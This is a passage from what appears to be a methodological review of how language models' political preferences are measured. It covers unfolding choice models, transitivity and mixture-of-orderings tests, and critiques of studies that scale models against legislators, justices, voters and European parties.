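- no, because the item is too far right: 1
- yes, from the item's left: e^(*β*(*d* + *h*))
- yes, from the item's right: e^(*β*(2*d* + *h*))
- no, because the item is too far left: e^(3*βd*)

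The probability of a yes is the sum of the two yes weights divided by the sum of all four. The table uses *β* = 2 throughout.

| Actor's position | Unfolding item, centre 0, *h* = 1 | Unfolding item, centre 3, *h* = 3 | Ordinary item, cutpoint 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

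The last two columns match because the peak of the second unfolding item lies beyond all the actors, so they all fall on its rising side. The unfolding model can therefore also reproduce ordinary items. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 actors and 400 items from the standard model, the two methods' estimated positions correlated at 0.997.

The model is harder to fit than the standard one because any no could come from either side. Very different sets of positions can therefore fit almost equally well, and an ordinary simulation may settle on one and never find the others. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery run several simulations in parallel, some of which accept unlikely moves more readily, and let neighbouring simulations exchange their current estimates.

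Duck-Mayr and Montgomery applied their unfolding model to the House of Representatives in early 2019. DW-NOMINATE had placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative Democrats, because she often joined Republicans in voting against her party's bills. The unfolding model ranked her and three allies, known as "the Squad", as by far the most liberal members, which fits their public statements. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's working paper gives the share of votes classified correctly by the unfolding model and by the standard model, which is one-dimensional NOMINATE for the House and Martin and Quinn's model for the Court.

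| Votes | Standard model | Unfolding model |
|---|---|---|
| House, all members | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| House, the Squad | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| House, the Squad, final passage of bills only | 88.8% | 95.5% |
| Supreme Court, 203 divided cases, 2010–16 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| Supreme Court, 45 cases with more than one dissent | 86.8% | 87.8% |

The gain is tiny for the House as a whole but large for the four members whose positions were in doubt. For the Court it is modest, although the most extreme justices on both sides voted together in about a quarter of the cases. Such cases provide almost no information about ideology under the standard model, but the unfolding model can use them, and the average uncertainty about a justice's position fell from 0.37 to 0.22. These figures measure fit to the same votes used to estimate the models, but cross-validation on the Court data found no sign of strong overfitting.

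Adding a second dimension to NOMINATE raised the share of the Squad's votes it classified correctly to 97.0 percent, but the unfolding model still did better. In a simulation with a real second dimension and no opposition from both ends, the unfolding model's positions correlated at 0.99 with those of one-dimensional NOMINATE. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery accept that someone could construct data in which their model misclassifies a second dimension as opposition from both ends.

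It is also hard to tell a real pattern from a few odd votes. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) fits a different unfolding model to the same House and finds that support for a package of chamber rules rises and then falls along the scale. Only three Democrats voted against it, including Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) raises the possibility that votes like these reflect occasional large random shocks rather than a different way of deciding.

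For language models, the risk is greatest with agree-or-disagree statements. One version may reject "taxes should fall slightly" because it opposes any cut, and another because it wants a large one. Naming two alternatives, such as a small cut and no cut, largely removes the ambiguity. To check existing items, the analyst can estimate positions from items with an unmistakable direction, then plot the yes rate on each doubtful item against those positions. Including the doubtful items in the estimate may pull the extremes towards the middle and hide a rise and fall in the yes rate. With 22 versions, an apparent rise and fall may depend on two or three of them, so the analyst should look for it across several similar items.

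### Choices that form a cycle

Suppose a single version uses each of the three orderings from the start of this section on a third of its draws. It picks A over B when it uses the ordering A, B, C or the ordering C, A, B, so two thirds of the time. It also picks B over C, and C over A, two thirds of the time. A single noisy ordering cannot produce this pattern, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

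Chawla and colleagues tested their seven models for a broader kind of inconsistency. The pairwise comparisons covered four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars.

The test checks *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate over C should be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. Chawla and colleagues ranked the options by their average share of wins. For every set of three options, they then calculated how far the top option's win rate over the bottom one fell short of this standard. In the three-ordering example, A beats C a third of the time instead of at least two thirds, so the shortfall is a third.

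Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a rising curve that predicts how often one option beats another from the gap between their average win shares, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. This held when they analysed each wording and each option order separately, so averaging over prompts does not explain the shortfalls.

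Most of the shortfalls were small. With wording and order fixed, the typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 on city populations) to 0.092 (OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine).

A shortfall does not necessarily mean that a model has more than one ordering. Strong stochastic transitivity follows when every option's utility is equally variable, but Thurstone's general model allows some utilities to vary more than others. Suppose the utilities of A and B have means of 0.2 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, while C's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A beats B 92 percent of the time and B beats C 54 percent of the time, but A beats C only 58 percent of the time.

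Thurstone's model with independent noise of this kind still cannot produce a cycle in which each option usually beats the next, so a cycle is stronger evidence against the model than a shortfall is. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

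### Several orderings in one version

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several internally consistent orderings. In their mixture model, the language model selects an ordering at random, using fixed weights, and makes a noisy choice according to it. The fit allows up to five orderings and estimates their utilities and weights. To summarise the weights, they calculate an effective number of orderings, which is 2 if two orderings are equally common and about 1.4 if one of the two is drawn 90 percent of the time.

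| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

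An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly, meaning the simulation did not settle reliably on an answer. The reported intervals for the other fits are very narrow, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek on the Moral Machine, but they depend on the mixture model being correct.

Chawla and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with known orderings. They report good recovery with up to four orderings, though they tested only one, two, three and five. With five, the method recovered the dominant ordering well but was less accurate about the rare ones. It also failed when many orderings closely resembled one another or when random choices dominated. Four of the 28 fits have effective numbers of orderings above four, close to the method's maximum of five, so those counts are the least trustworthy.

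The mixture model predicted hidden pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on the other two tasks. This is evidence that some models have more than one ordering, but multiple orderings don't explain all the inconsistency. For example, Gemma 4 31B fails the transitivity test on the Moral Machine under every wording and order, yet the mixture model finds only one ordering there.

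Chawla and colleagues also point out that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated noise. For example, a model's concern for children might vary from draw to draw, raising or lowering the value of every option involving a child at the same time.

An ordering also need not represent a set of values. When DeepSeek-R1 ranks 50 cities by population, two of its orderings place Denver third and the dominant one places it 41st, which looks like confusion about one fact. The Moral Machine orderings are easier to interpret. The largest human component, with 59 percent of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, while another with 26 percent favors doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first. Gemma 3 12B's orderings resemble neither, and the two Gemma models' average rankings correlate at only 0.06, so models in the same family need not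 have similar preferences.

If versions use several orderings, an averaged position can misdescribe a change. Suppose a version acts as if it were at −2 on some draws and at 2 on the others, and each new release uses the left-wing position less often. Suppose also that three items have a discrimination of 2 and cutpoints at −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

| Share of draws at −2 | Actual yes rates on the three items | Fitted single position | Yes rates implied by that position |
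|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41, 0.21, 0.15 | −1.1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.56, 0.40, 0.29 | −0.4 | 0.91, 0.33, 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.71, 0.60, 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.98, 0.67, 0.09 |

Every release answers each user from one of the same two extreme positions, and only the odds of each position change between releases. The fitted position nevertheless moves smoothly from −1.1 to 0.4, which wrongly suggests that a left-leaning model is becoming moderate.

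If a version switches between orderings from one conversation to the next, its yes rates will vary much less from item to item than a single position implies. To detect this, the analyst needs repeated draws on items whose cutpoints lie well to either side of the fitted position. A very inconsistent version with one position could produce similarly flat rates, so the analyst should also ask several questions in the same conversation. If the version keeps to one ordering throughout each conversation, its answers will agree more within conversations than between them. However, they may also agree because earlier answers in a conversation influence later ones.

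### Improving one option

Another way to test an ordering is to make an option better and see whether the model chooses it more often. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, partly to test the claim that coherent values emerge in larger models. For each outcome, they identified one desirable or undesirable property, such as the severity of a recession. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. After people and another language model checked the ladders, 100 remained.

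The experiment covered 16 language model configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. Each of the seven steps in a ladder of improving outcomes was compared with the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement. This gives seven win rates for each ladder and statement, which should never fall as the outcome improves. If a model usually prefers the improved outcome to the original, but the improved outcome's win rate against a third option is lower by more than sampling noise, the model's choices violate strong stochastic transitivity.

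On average, only 59.5 percent of the sequences passed. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so they could identify the better outcomes. The failures appeared when the models compared the steps with outside options.

| Model | Better step chosen in direct comparison | Sequences that never fell | Sequences with a significant trend |
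|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning off | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning on | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning on | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's. Size made no consistent difference within the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle model, Mini, scored highest with reasoning on or off.

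The pass rate is an indirect measure of coherence because a sequence also passes if its win rates never change. A model that did not respond to the improvements at all would score 100 percent, as would a position-locked model, whose win rate would always be 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate in the study, which partly reflects a weak response to the improvements. It also has the smallest share of sequences with a significant trend, and its average win rates are nearly flat from step to step.

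The measure is also strict, because one fall among six steps fails the whole sequence. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean a fall at only about 8 percent of steps. A version of GLM-4.5 without post-training had the lowest score, 10.1 percent. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its exact probabilities instead of its chosen letters, so even a tiny fall counted as a failure.

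Ajayi and colleagues ran the trials at temperature 0, so ten repeats in one order may contain little more information than one. The trend test uses all 20 trials for each pair, so it probably overstates the evidence. They describe the models' choices as decisive because most win rates were near 0 or 1, but the temperature setting may partly explain those win rates.

### When a rough line is good enough

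The same study also provides evidence that a simple summary can work despite these failures. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a choice model to 80 percent of the pairs for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. In the model, each step up a ladder adds the same amount to the log-odds of choosing the outcome, and each comparison statement has its own strength.

Across the models, the average score for these predictions was 0.918. The score is the probability that the choice model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen trial in which the language model picked the ladder's outcome than to one in which it did not. Shuffling the step numbers lowered the score to 0.664, so the steps carry much of the information. Even the GLM-4.5 version that passed only 10.1 percent of the monotonicity tests scored 0.794.

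This result is consistent with the frequent reversals. A win rate that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with one small dip fails the strict test, but a straight line still predicts most of the choices. Similarly, one-dimensional NOMINATE classified 95 percent of votes in the U.S. House correctly but misplaced some of its most liberal members.

Placing versions roughly on a line may be enough to predict how a typical version will answer a typical item. Showing that a particular version has moved requires more accuracy, because a spatial model can predict well on average and still be wrong about that version. For example, NOMINATE's predictions did no better than chance at separating the Squad's yes votes from their no votes on final passage of bills. An analyst comparing two releases should therefore check held-out predictions separately for each release and subject before interpreting the distance between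 the releases.

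## Studies that place language models on political scales

Most political scores for language models come from questionnaires. A few studies instead have models vote on real bills, court cases or motions, and compare the models' votes with those of legislators, judges or parties whose politics readers already know. The results are meaningful only if the models' votes fit the scale derived from the human votes.

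### Three roles, three scales

Aldahoul and colleagues ran the largest such study, which they posted in May 2025 and have since revised. They tested 43 models in three roles, each with its own items and comparison group.

| | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the prompt | Member of the House | Supreme Court judge | US voter in a survey |
| Permitted answers | Yay, Nay, Abstain | Side A, Side B, Neither | Support, Oppose |
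| Items | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 1,749 cases, 2006–2026 | 46 policy questions |
| People | 1,327 legislators | 16 justices | 60,000 respondents |
| Models on the scale | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Method | NOMINATE, two dimensions | Bayesian choice model, one dimension | Principal component analysis |

The researchers left out committee and procedural votes in Congress because a short prompt gives a model too little context for them. They took the survey questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey of American voters, and repeated the exercise with the 2024 edition.

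On the main dimension of the congressional scale, the models are to the left of the typical Republican and spread across most of the gap between the parties. On the court scale, every model is to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Anthony Kennedy, and a few are further left than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. On the voter scale, every model is on the Democratic side. The average strong Republican scores about +4.2 and the average strong Democrat about −3. Some models, such as GPT-4o, score lower than the average strong Democrat, while the most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

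Aldahoul and colleagues also report that the models are very liberal on the second congressional dimension, which they interpret as civil rights and social justice. This result is hard to use because they describe it inconsistently. They say the positive end of the dimension is conservative, but then place most models both well above the Republicans and on the liberal side of the Democrats.

Their main conclusion is that moderate overall scores hide strongly partisan positions on particular issues. They scored each model separately on each issue, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1. Mistral Large, for example, scores −0.46 on immigration and 0.84 on policing. But strongly conservative positions are rare. Across all models and issues, about half of the scores are below 0 and only about 3 percent are above 1.

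A second measure, the variance of an actor's answers, helps to interpret the word "moderate". Aldahoul and colleagues calculated it by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. If an actor gives the conservative answer to a share *p* of the items, the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 if it always takes the same side and 1 if it splits evenly. They used a similar measure for bills and cases, based on whether a model sided with the typical Republican or the typical Democrat.

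| Items | Typical variance for models | Implied split between the two sides | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 0.60 | 82 to 18 | 0.61 for strong partisans, 0.79 for the median voter |
| Bills | 0.66 | 79 to 21 | 0.19 for legislators, measured against their own party |
| Court cases | 0.99 | 55 to 45 | 0.30 for justices, measured against their own bloc |

The language models answer the survey about as consistently as strong partisans do. On court cases, they side with each bloc almost equally often, as they would if they chose at random, and a choice model tends to place random responders near the middle. Aldahoul and colleagues say that the text of a case or bill rarely makes its political direction obvious. A central position on the court scale is therefore weak evidence that a language model has moderate views about the law.

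### Models that change places

Several models are near one end of the first scale but not near the same end of the others, so the three scales do not appear to measure a single trait. The table lists placements that the paper singles out. A dash means the paper does not name the model for that scale.

| Model | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 Turbo | Among the most conservative | Among the closest to the centre | Among the most liberal |
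| Phi 3.5 MoE | Among the most liberal | – | Among the most conservative |
| Nemotron 3 120B | – | Among the closest to the centre | Among the most liberal |
| Calme 3.3 3B | Among the most liberal | Among the most liberal | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Among the most liberal | Among the most liberal | – |

GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, changes sides most clearly between the two scales. It may answer differently as a legislator than as a voter, or respond differently to bills than to survey questions. The scales also use different methods and comparison groups, and the model may have given too few usable answers on one or both.

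There is some evidence for the last explanation. In tests of the voter prompt's wording, GLM 5 Turbo gave a usable answer to both the original and the reworded question on only 19 percent of items. When the researchers removed the instruction to pretend to be a voter, that figure fell to zero. (On the few items it did answer under both wordings, its answers were consistent.)

Its issue scores are also odd. On government spending, 29 of the 39 models in the issue-by-issue results score exactly −0.24. The simplest explanation is that all 29 gave the liberal answer to every spending question. If so, no model that answered the questions should score much lower, but GLM 5 Turbo scores −1.23 and Qwen 3.5 35B scores −1.00, possibly because the analysis gave missing answers a numerical value. GLM 5 Turbo also scores 1.92 on immigration and 1.26 on abortion, further right than the average strong Republican.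 The unweighted average of its eight issue scores is −0.03, to the right of GPT-4o's −0.22, although the overall scale weights issues differently.

The published results cannot separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence in the paper | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The role changes the answers | The wording checks cover only the voter role | Ask the same items in all three roles |
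| Bills and survey questions measure different things | Models are less consistent on bills and cases | Rewrite the bills as survey questions and keep the role fixed |
| The method or comparison group changes the scale | Every scale differs in both | Apply one method to both tables |
| Missing answers distort the score | Few usable answers and some implausible issue scores | Rescore using only answered items, and report their number |

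Until someone runs such tests, GLM 5 Turbo's two positions are best treated as unexplained. They don't show that it has conservative views on legislation and liberal views on policy.

### A small model at the liberal extreme

Llama 3.2 1B is the smallest model in the study and the least stable. Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the order of the permitted answers and measured how well each model's responses agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.10 on bills and −0.01 on the 2022 survey. Its vote on a bill therefore depends on the order in which the prompt lists the answers, and its extreme position on the congressional scale is almost no evidence of its preferences.

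The paper also reports conflicting results for Llama 3.2. The main text places it among the most liberal on the congressional scale, but a supplementary analysis, which counts how often each model agrees with each party in the Congress of 2023–25, places it among the most Republican. The supplementary text may date from an earlier version of the study. A tendency to vote yes could also produce both results. The party that controls a chamber largely decides which bills reach a vote, so a model that nearly always votes yes will appear to side with whichever party is in control. Knowing how often the model voted yes would help to determine whether this explains the conflict.

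The court result is harder to dismiss because Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.96 there when the researchers shuffled the answers. Its answers are stable, but they may not reflect the content of the cases. If shuffling changed only the order in which the prompt listed "Side A" and "Side B", and not which party each label stood for, a model that favoured the words "Side A" would still pass the test. Swapping the two parties' labels would reveal that bias.

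### When models and people can share a scale

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to put voters and legislators on a single scale by fitting one choice model to both groups' answers. The main condition for this *joint scaling*, which Lewis and Tausanovitch examined, is that items work the same way for both groups, without differential item functioning. Jessee added that the larger group can determine the dimension, which may then not describe differences within the smaller group. Both found that such assumptions rarely held. Aldahoul and colleagues do not test either condition for language models.

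The items could easily work differently for models than for legislators. Suppose every bill has a discrimination of 2 and a cutpoint at 0. On half of the bills, a model votes like a legislator at −1. On the other half, it misses the partisan meaning and votes yes 80 percent of the time because the summary describes benefits. The model's estimated position then depends on which party's bills are in the second half.

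| Where yes is the left-wing vote, in the second half | Left-wing votes overall | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| On 80% of bills | 78% | −0.63 |
| On 50% of bills | 69% | −0.40 |
| On 20% of bills | 60% | −0.20 |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows, and none of the estimates is −1. A standard test for differential item functioning could find the faulty bills if there were many independent models, but with 42 models from a limited number of developers, it would detect only large differences. A simpler check is whether each model's position predicts its held-out votes about as well as a legislator's does.

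The size of each group also affects which trait a one-dimensional fit follows. Suppose people differ only in ideology, with a variance of 1. Models differ little in ideology, with a variance of 0.1, but more in a habit such as favouring the side the prompt names first, with a variance of 0.6. If both traits affect the answers equally strongly, the fit will mainly follow the trait that varies more in the pooled data.

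| Scale | People | Models | Pooled variance from ideology | Pooled variance from the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 1,327 | 42 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Supreme Court | 16 | 40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Voters | 60,000 | 41 | 1.00 | 0.0004 |

Legislators and voters far outnumber the models, so the models have little influence on what those two scales measure. Under the same assumptions, the habit would be the main dimension of the court scale, even though it does not divide the justices.

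The models probably have even more influence on the court scale than their number alone would give them. At most nine justices vote on a case, while every model could answer all 1,749 cases. Some models often replied "Neither", but together the models still supplied roughly two to five times as many decisive answers as the justices. In addition, 305 of the cases have no recorded votes by individual justices, so the models' answers alone determine how those cases relate to the scale.

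Aldahoul and colleagues required only that Antonin Scalia fall on the conservative side of the scale and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side, yet the other justices also separate into recognisable blocs. The dimension is therefore at least partly ideological. Surprisingly, Kennedy, who often cast the deciding vote in close cases, comes out as more conservative than Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Kennedy and Barrett never served together, so comparing them depends on colleagues who served with both and on the models, which answered cases from both periods and so link them. If the models respond differently to older and newer cases, the justices' estimated positions relative to one another could shift.

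An analyst could test how much the models affect the scale by estimating the justices' positions and the case parameters without them, then placing the models by fixed-parameter scoring. If leaving the models out changed the justices' order, the models had helped define the scale. But each case has so few votes that its parameter estimates would be too noisy to treat as exact.

### Votes that a model may remember

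Most of these bills and cases date from before the models' training, so a model could answer partly from memory. It may have read a bill's final vote count, which legislators didn't know when they voted, and news reports about which party supported the bill.

Memory of the bills could affect the results. A model that recalls that a bill passed may vote yes for that reason, which has the same effect as the habit in the worked example. A model that associates a bill with a Democratic president may give the Democratic answer without considering the policy. That produces a partisan pattern, but one that may disappear on new bills with no known sponsor. In both cases, the item works differently for models than it did for legislators, so the first condition of joint scaling fails.

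The simplest test for memory is to compare a model's position on bills from before and after its training cutoff. Because the agenda also changes over time, the comparison should include models with earlier or later cutoffs. If each model's votes change at its own cutoff, memory is a likely cause. The analyst can also ask the model how each party voted on a bill, then check whether the model's own votes are more partisan on bills where it answers correctly. Rewriting a bill without its title, date and sponsors gives another comparison, although a well-known bill may still be recognisable.

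The survey questions have a related problem, since published polls report which party's voters hold each view. But in the voter role, the model is explicitly told to imitate a kind of person, so its answers draw partly on knowledge of public opinion. The resulting score may describe the imitated voter more than the answers the model would give as itself.

### Changing the prompt

Aldahoul and colleagues tested how much the role and wording matter by asking the models the survey questions under five other prompts. Three kept the voter role but changed the verb, one dropped the role, and one asked the model to answer as a language model. They compared the answers with the originals using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They counted refusals and other unusable replies as a third kind of answer.

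| Prompt | Average kappa, 33 models that mostly answered | Average kappa, all models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Voter role, reworded | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| No role | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| "As a language model" | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The researchers conclude that the positions hardly depend on the wording, but the figures support a weaker claim. If a model splits its answers evenly between support and opposition, a kappa of 0.72 means that about one answer in seven changes. These changes may cancel out and leave the overall position almost the same, but kappa cannot show whether they do. Reporting each model's position under every prompt would show this directly.

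The first column includes only the 33 models that took a stance on at least half of the items under every prompt, so it leaves out the models for which the role matters most. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave usable answers on 87 percent of items when the researchers reworded the voter role, but on 2 percent when they removed it. None of these checks covered the bills or the court cases, so the effect of telling a model to act as a legislator or a judge is still unknown.

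### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then use *instruction tuning* to make it follow requests and answer in an approved way. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models. Each version answered every survey question five times in each order. The researchers then scored its most common answers on a scale estimated from human respondents alone. This is better than fitting the scale to humans and models together, because the models' answers cannot affect the scale. The table uses the 2022 questions.

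| Model | Move to the left after tuning | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 46% | 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 26% | 17% |

All three tuned versions end up near the average strong Democrat, and the 2024 questions give a similar result. The researchers take this as evidence that tuning, more than the original training text, introduces or greatly strengthens the partisan lean.

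Tuning clearly changes the answers, but a central score for a base model is hard to interpret. The base version of Qwen gave conservative answers 46 percent of the time, which could reflect balanced views or a failure to respond to the content. It gave mostly the same answers in both orders, which rules out a strong position bias. However, a model that tended to say "Support" whatever the policy would also give the same answers in both orders, and it would get a central score if "Support" was the liberal answer on about half of the questions. Base models are not trained to answer survey questions, so tuning may partly reveal a lean that the base model already had.

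Llama's base version is the most informative case. It would be very unlikely to give only 12 conservative answers out of 46 if it were choosing at random, so it probably leaned left before tuning. Llama also shifted the least during tuning. The comparison fails for a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever answer came first, and the researchers rightly excluded it. To test whether tuning created a lean or led the model to express one it already had, they could ask each question in a reversed form, so that a base model with real preferences would have to switch from "Support" to "Oppose".

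### Motions in three European parliaments

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared models with parties instead of individual politicians. They collected 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022–24, 10,584 Norwegian motions from 2018–24 and 2,480 Spanish votes from 2016–25. They removed the introductory arguments from each motion so that only the proposed action could influence the model. They gave the model no role and told it to vote for or against, with abstention also allowed for Spain. They tested one Norwegian model, one Spanish model and eight general models, which were fairly old or small and included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

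To place the models, Chen and colleagues used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10. One scale runs from the economic left to the right, and the other from liberal to traditional positions on social questions. They fitted a regression that predicts these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression's predictions accounted for between 81 and 97 percent of the variation in the ratings.

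Fitting the regression to parties alone keeps the models from defining the scale, which avoids the main weakness of the court analysis. The method still assumes that the same vote indicates the same political position for a model as for a party. Accurate predictions for parties can't establish that assumption, because parties vote in disciplined patterns that a model may not share.

The models' positions differ between countries. They fall near the Labour Party and parties to its left on Norwegian motions, and between the moderate left and the centre on Spanish votes. In the Netherlands, they score about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on social questions, where the Dutch progressive parties score only 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues summarise the overall result as centre-left on economics and liberal on social questions, but the Dutch social scores don't fit that summary. The Dutch scores may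 not reflect centrist views either, since a model whose votes followed no party's pattern would also tend to land near the average.

A simpler comparison, the share of votes on which a model and a party agree, shows a stronger lean. In all three countries, the models agree most with left-wing parties and least with far-right parties. These rates can mislead because they also depend on how often the model and the party vote "for". If a left-wing party supports 70 percent of motions and a right-wing party supports 40 percent, a model that always votes "for" will agree with them at those same rates, regardless of what the motions propose.

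Norway provides a natural test of this explanation, because a Labour-led government replaced a Conservative-led one in October 2021. Opposition parties usually support more motions than governing parties. If a habit of voting "for" explains the results, the models should agree more with the Conservatives after that party went into opposition. If the models still side with Labour and its allies, the lean is more likely to be about policy.

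The Dutch data also help test whether memory explains the models' answers. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5's training data, and all the Dutch motions are from 2022 or later. GPT-3.5 therefore cannot have remembered the outcomes, yet it shares the general pattern of siding with left-wing parties, so memory cannot fully explain that pattern.

### Attributing the same motion to different parties

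The study's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that does not need a political scale. Chen and colleagues showed the model each motion again, once for every party in the parliament, with that party named as the author, and counted how often the model's vote changed. The text stayed the same, so a consistent change must come from the party's name.

Most models became less likely to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, such as the Dutch PVV or the Spanish Vox. GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. Other models responded less coherently. Llama 2 7B often became more supportive whichever party the prompt named, and the Spanish model changed its votes in both directions for the same parties. These changes look more like sensitivity to any new wording than bias against a party.

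The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose" or reversing their order. Small models such as Mistral 7B changed their votes most often, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed theirs. The overall pattern of agreement with parties remained nearly the same. The two GPT models' votes are therefore unlikely to result from the particular wording of the prompt, though they could still reflect a tendency to favour one answer that persists across all of these changes.

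*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well models predict the votes of members of the European Parliament, and finds that the predictions are more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups. This measures what a model knows or assumes about other people. A model could predict a group well because the group votes predictably, so higher accuracy does not show that the model is politically closer to that group.

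### Separating avoidance from position

Unlike the studies above, which pushed models to choose a side, Wachter and colleagues let the six models described earlier respond freely to political statements. Another language model then classified each response on a four-point scale of agreement or as a refusal to take a position.

| Model | Responses that avoided a position |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% |
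| GPT-3.5, liberal version | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, conservative version | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, liberal version | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, conservative version | 12.6% |

The first stage of their analysis gives each model an avoidance score, and the second estimates its left–right position using only the remaining responses. The second stage treats the four levels of agreement as ordered steps, and the distance between steps can vary by statement. Scoring avoidance separately distinguishes a model that never answers from one that gives balanced answers, whereas coding every refusal as neutral would make them look the same.

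On the left–right scale, both untuned models fall between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models are less biased than earlier studies claimed. The high rate of avoidance supports part of this conclusion, since GPT-3.5 would seldom have given a clear political opinion to a user who asked about these statements. The claim about balance is weaker, because a wide range of positions lies between two deliberately biased models, including clearly liberal ones.

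The second stage also depends on which statements the models answered. GPT-3.5 took a position in only about 820 of its 11,025 responses. If it avoids the statements on which it would lean most strongly, the remaining responses will make it look too moderate, and fitting the two stages separately cannot correct for this. The classifier may also affect the results, because it could count a response that explains both sides and then mildly agrees as either agreement or avoidance. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study.

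GPT-3.5 behaved very differently when Aldahoul and colleagues asked it for a single word. It gave usable answers to about 98 percent of the survey items, even when the prompt addressed it as a language model, so it did not need to play a voter to answer. The one-word requirement more likely explains this, although the two studies also used different questions and perhaps different releases. Its forced answers lean liberal, while its free responses mostly decline to take a side. An auditor should report both, since a new version could avoid more questions while its forced choices stay the same.

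## Whether the estimate carries over to other instruments and to behaviour

GPT-3.5 took sides when researchers required a one-word answer, but mostly avoided taking sides when it could answer freely. A measured preference may therefore depend partly on the *instrument*, meaning the prompt format and scoring rule used to measure it. If all the answers came from one instrument, researchers cannot tell from a choice model's fit how much the instrument affected the measured preference.

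### Dividing up the variation

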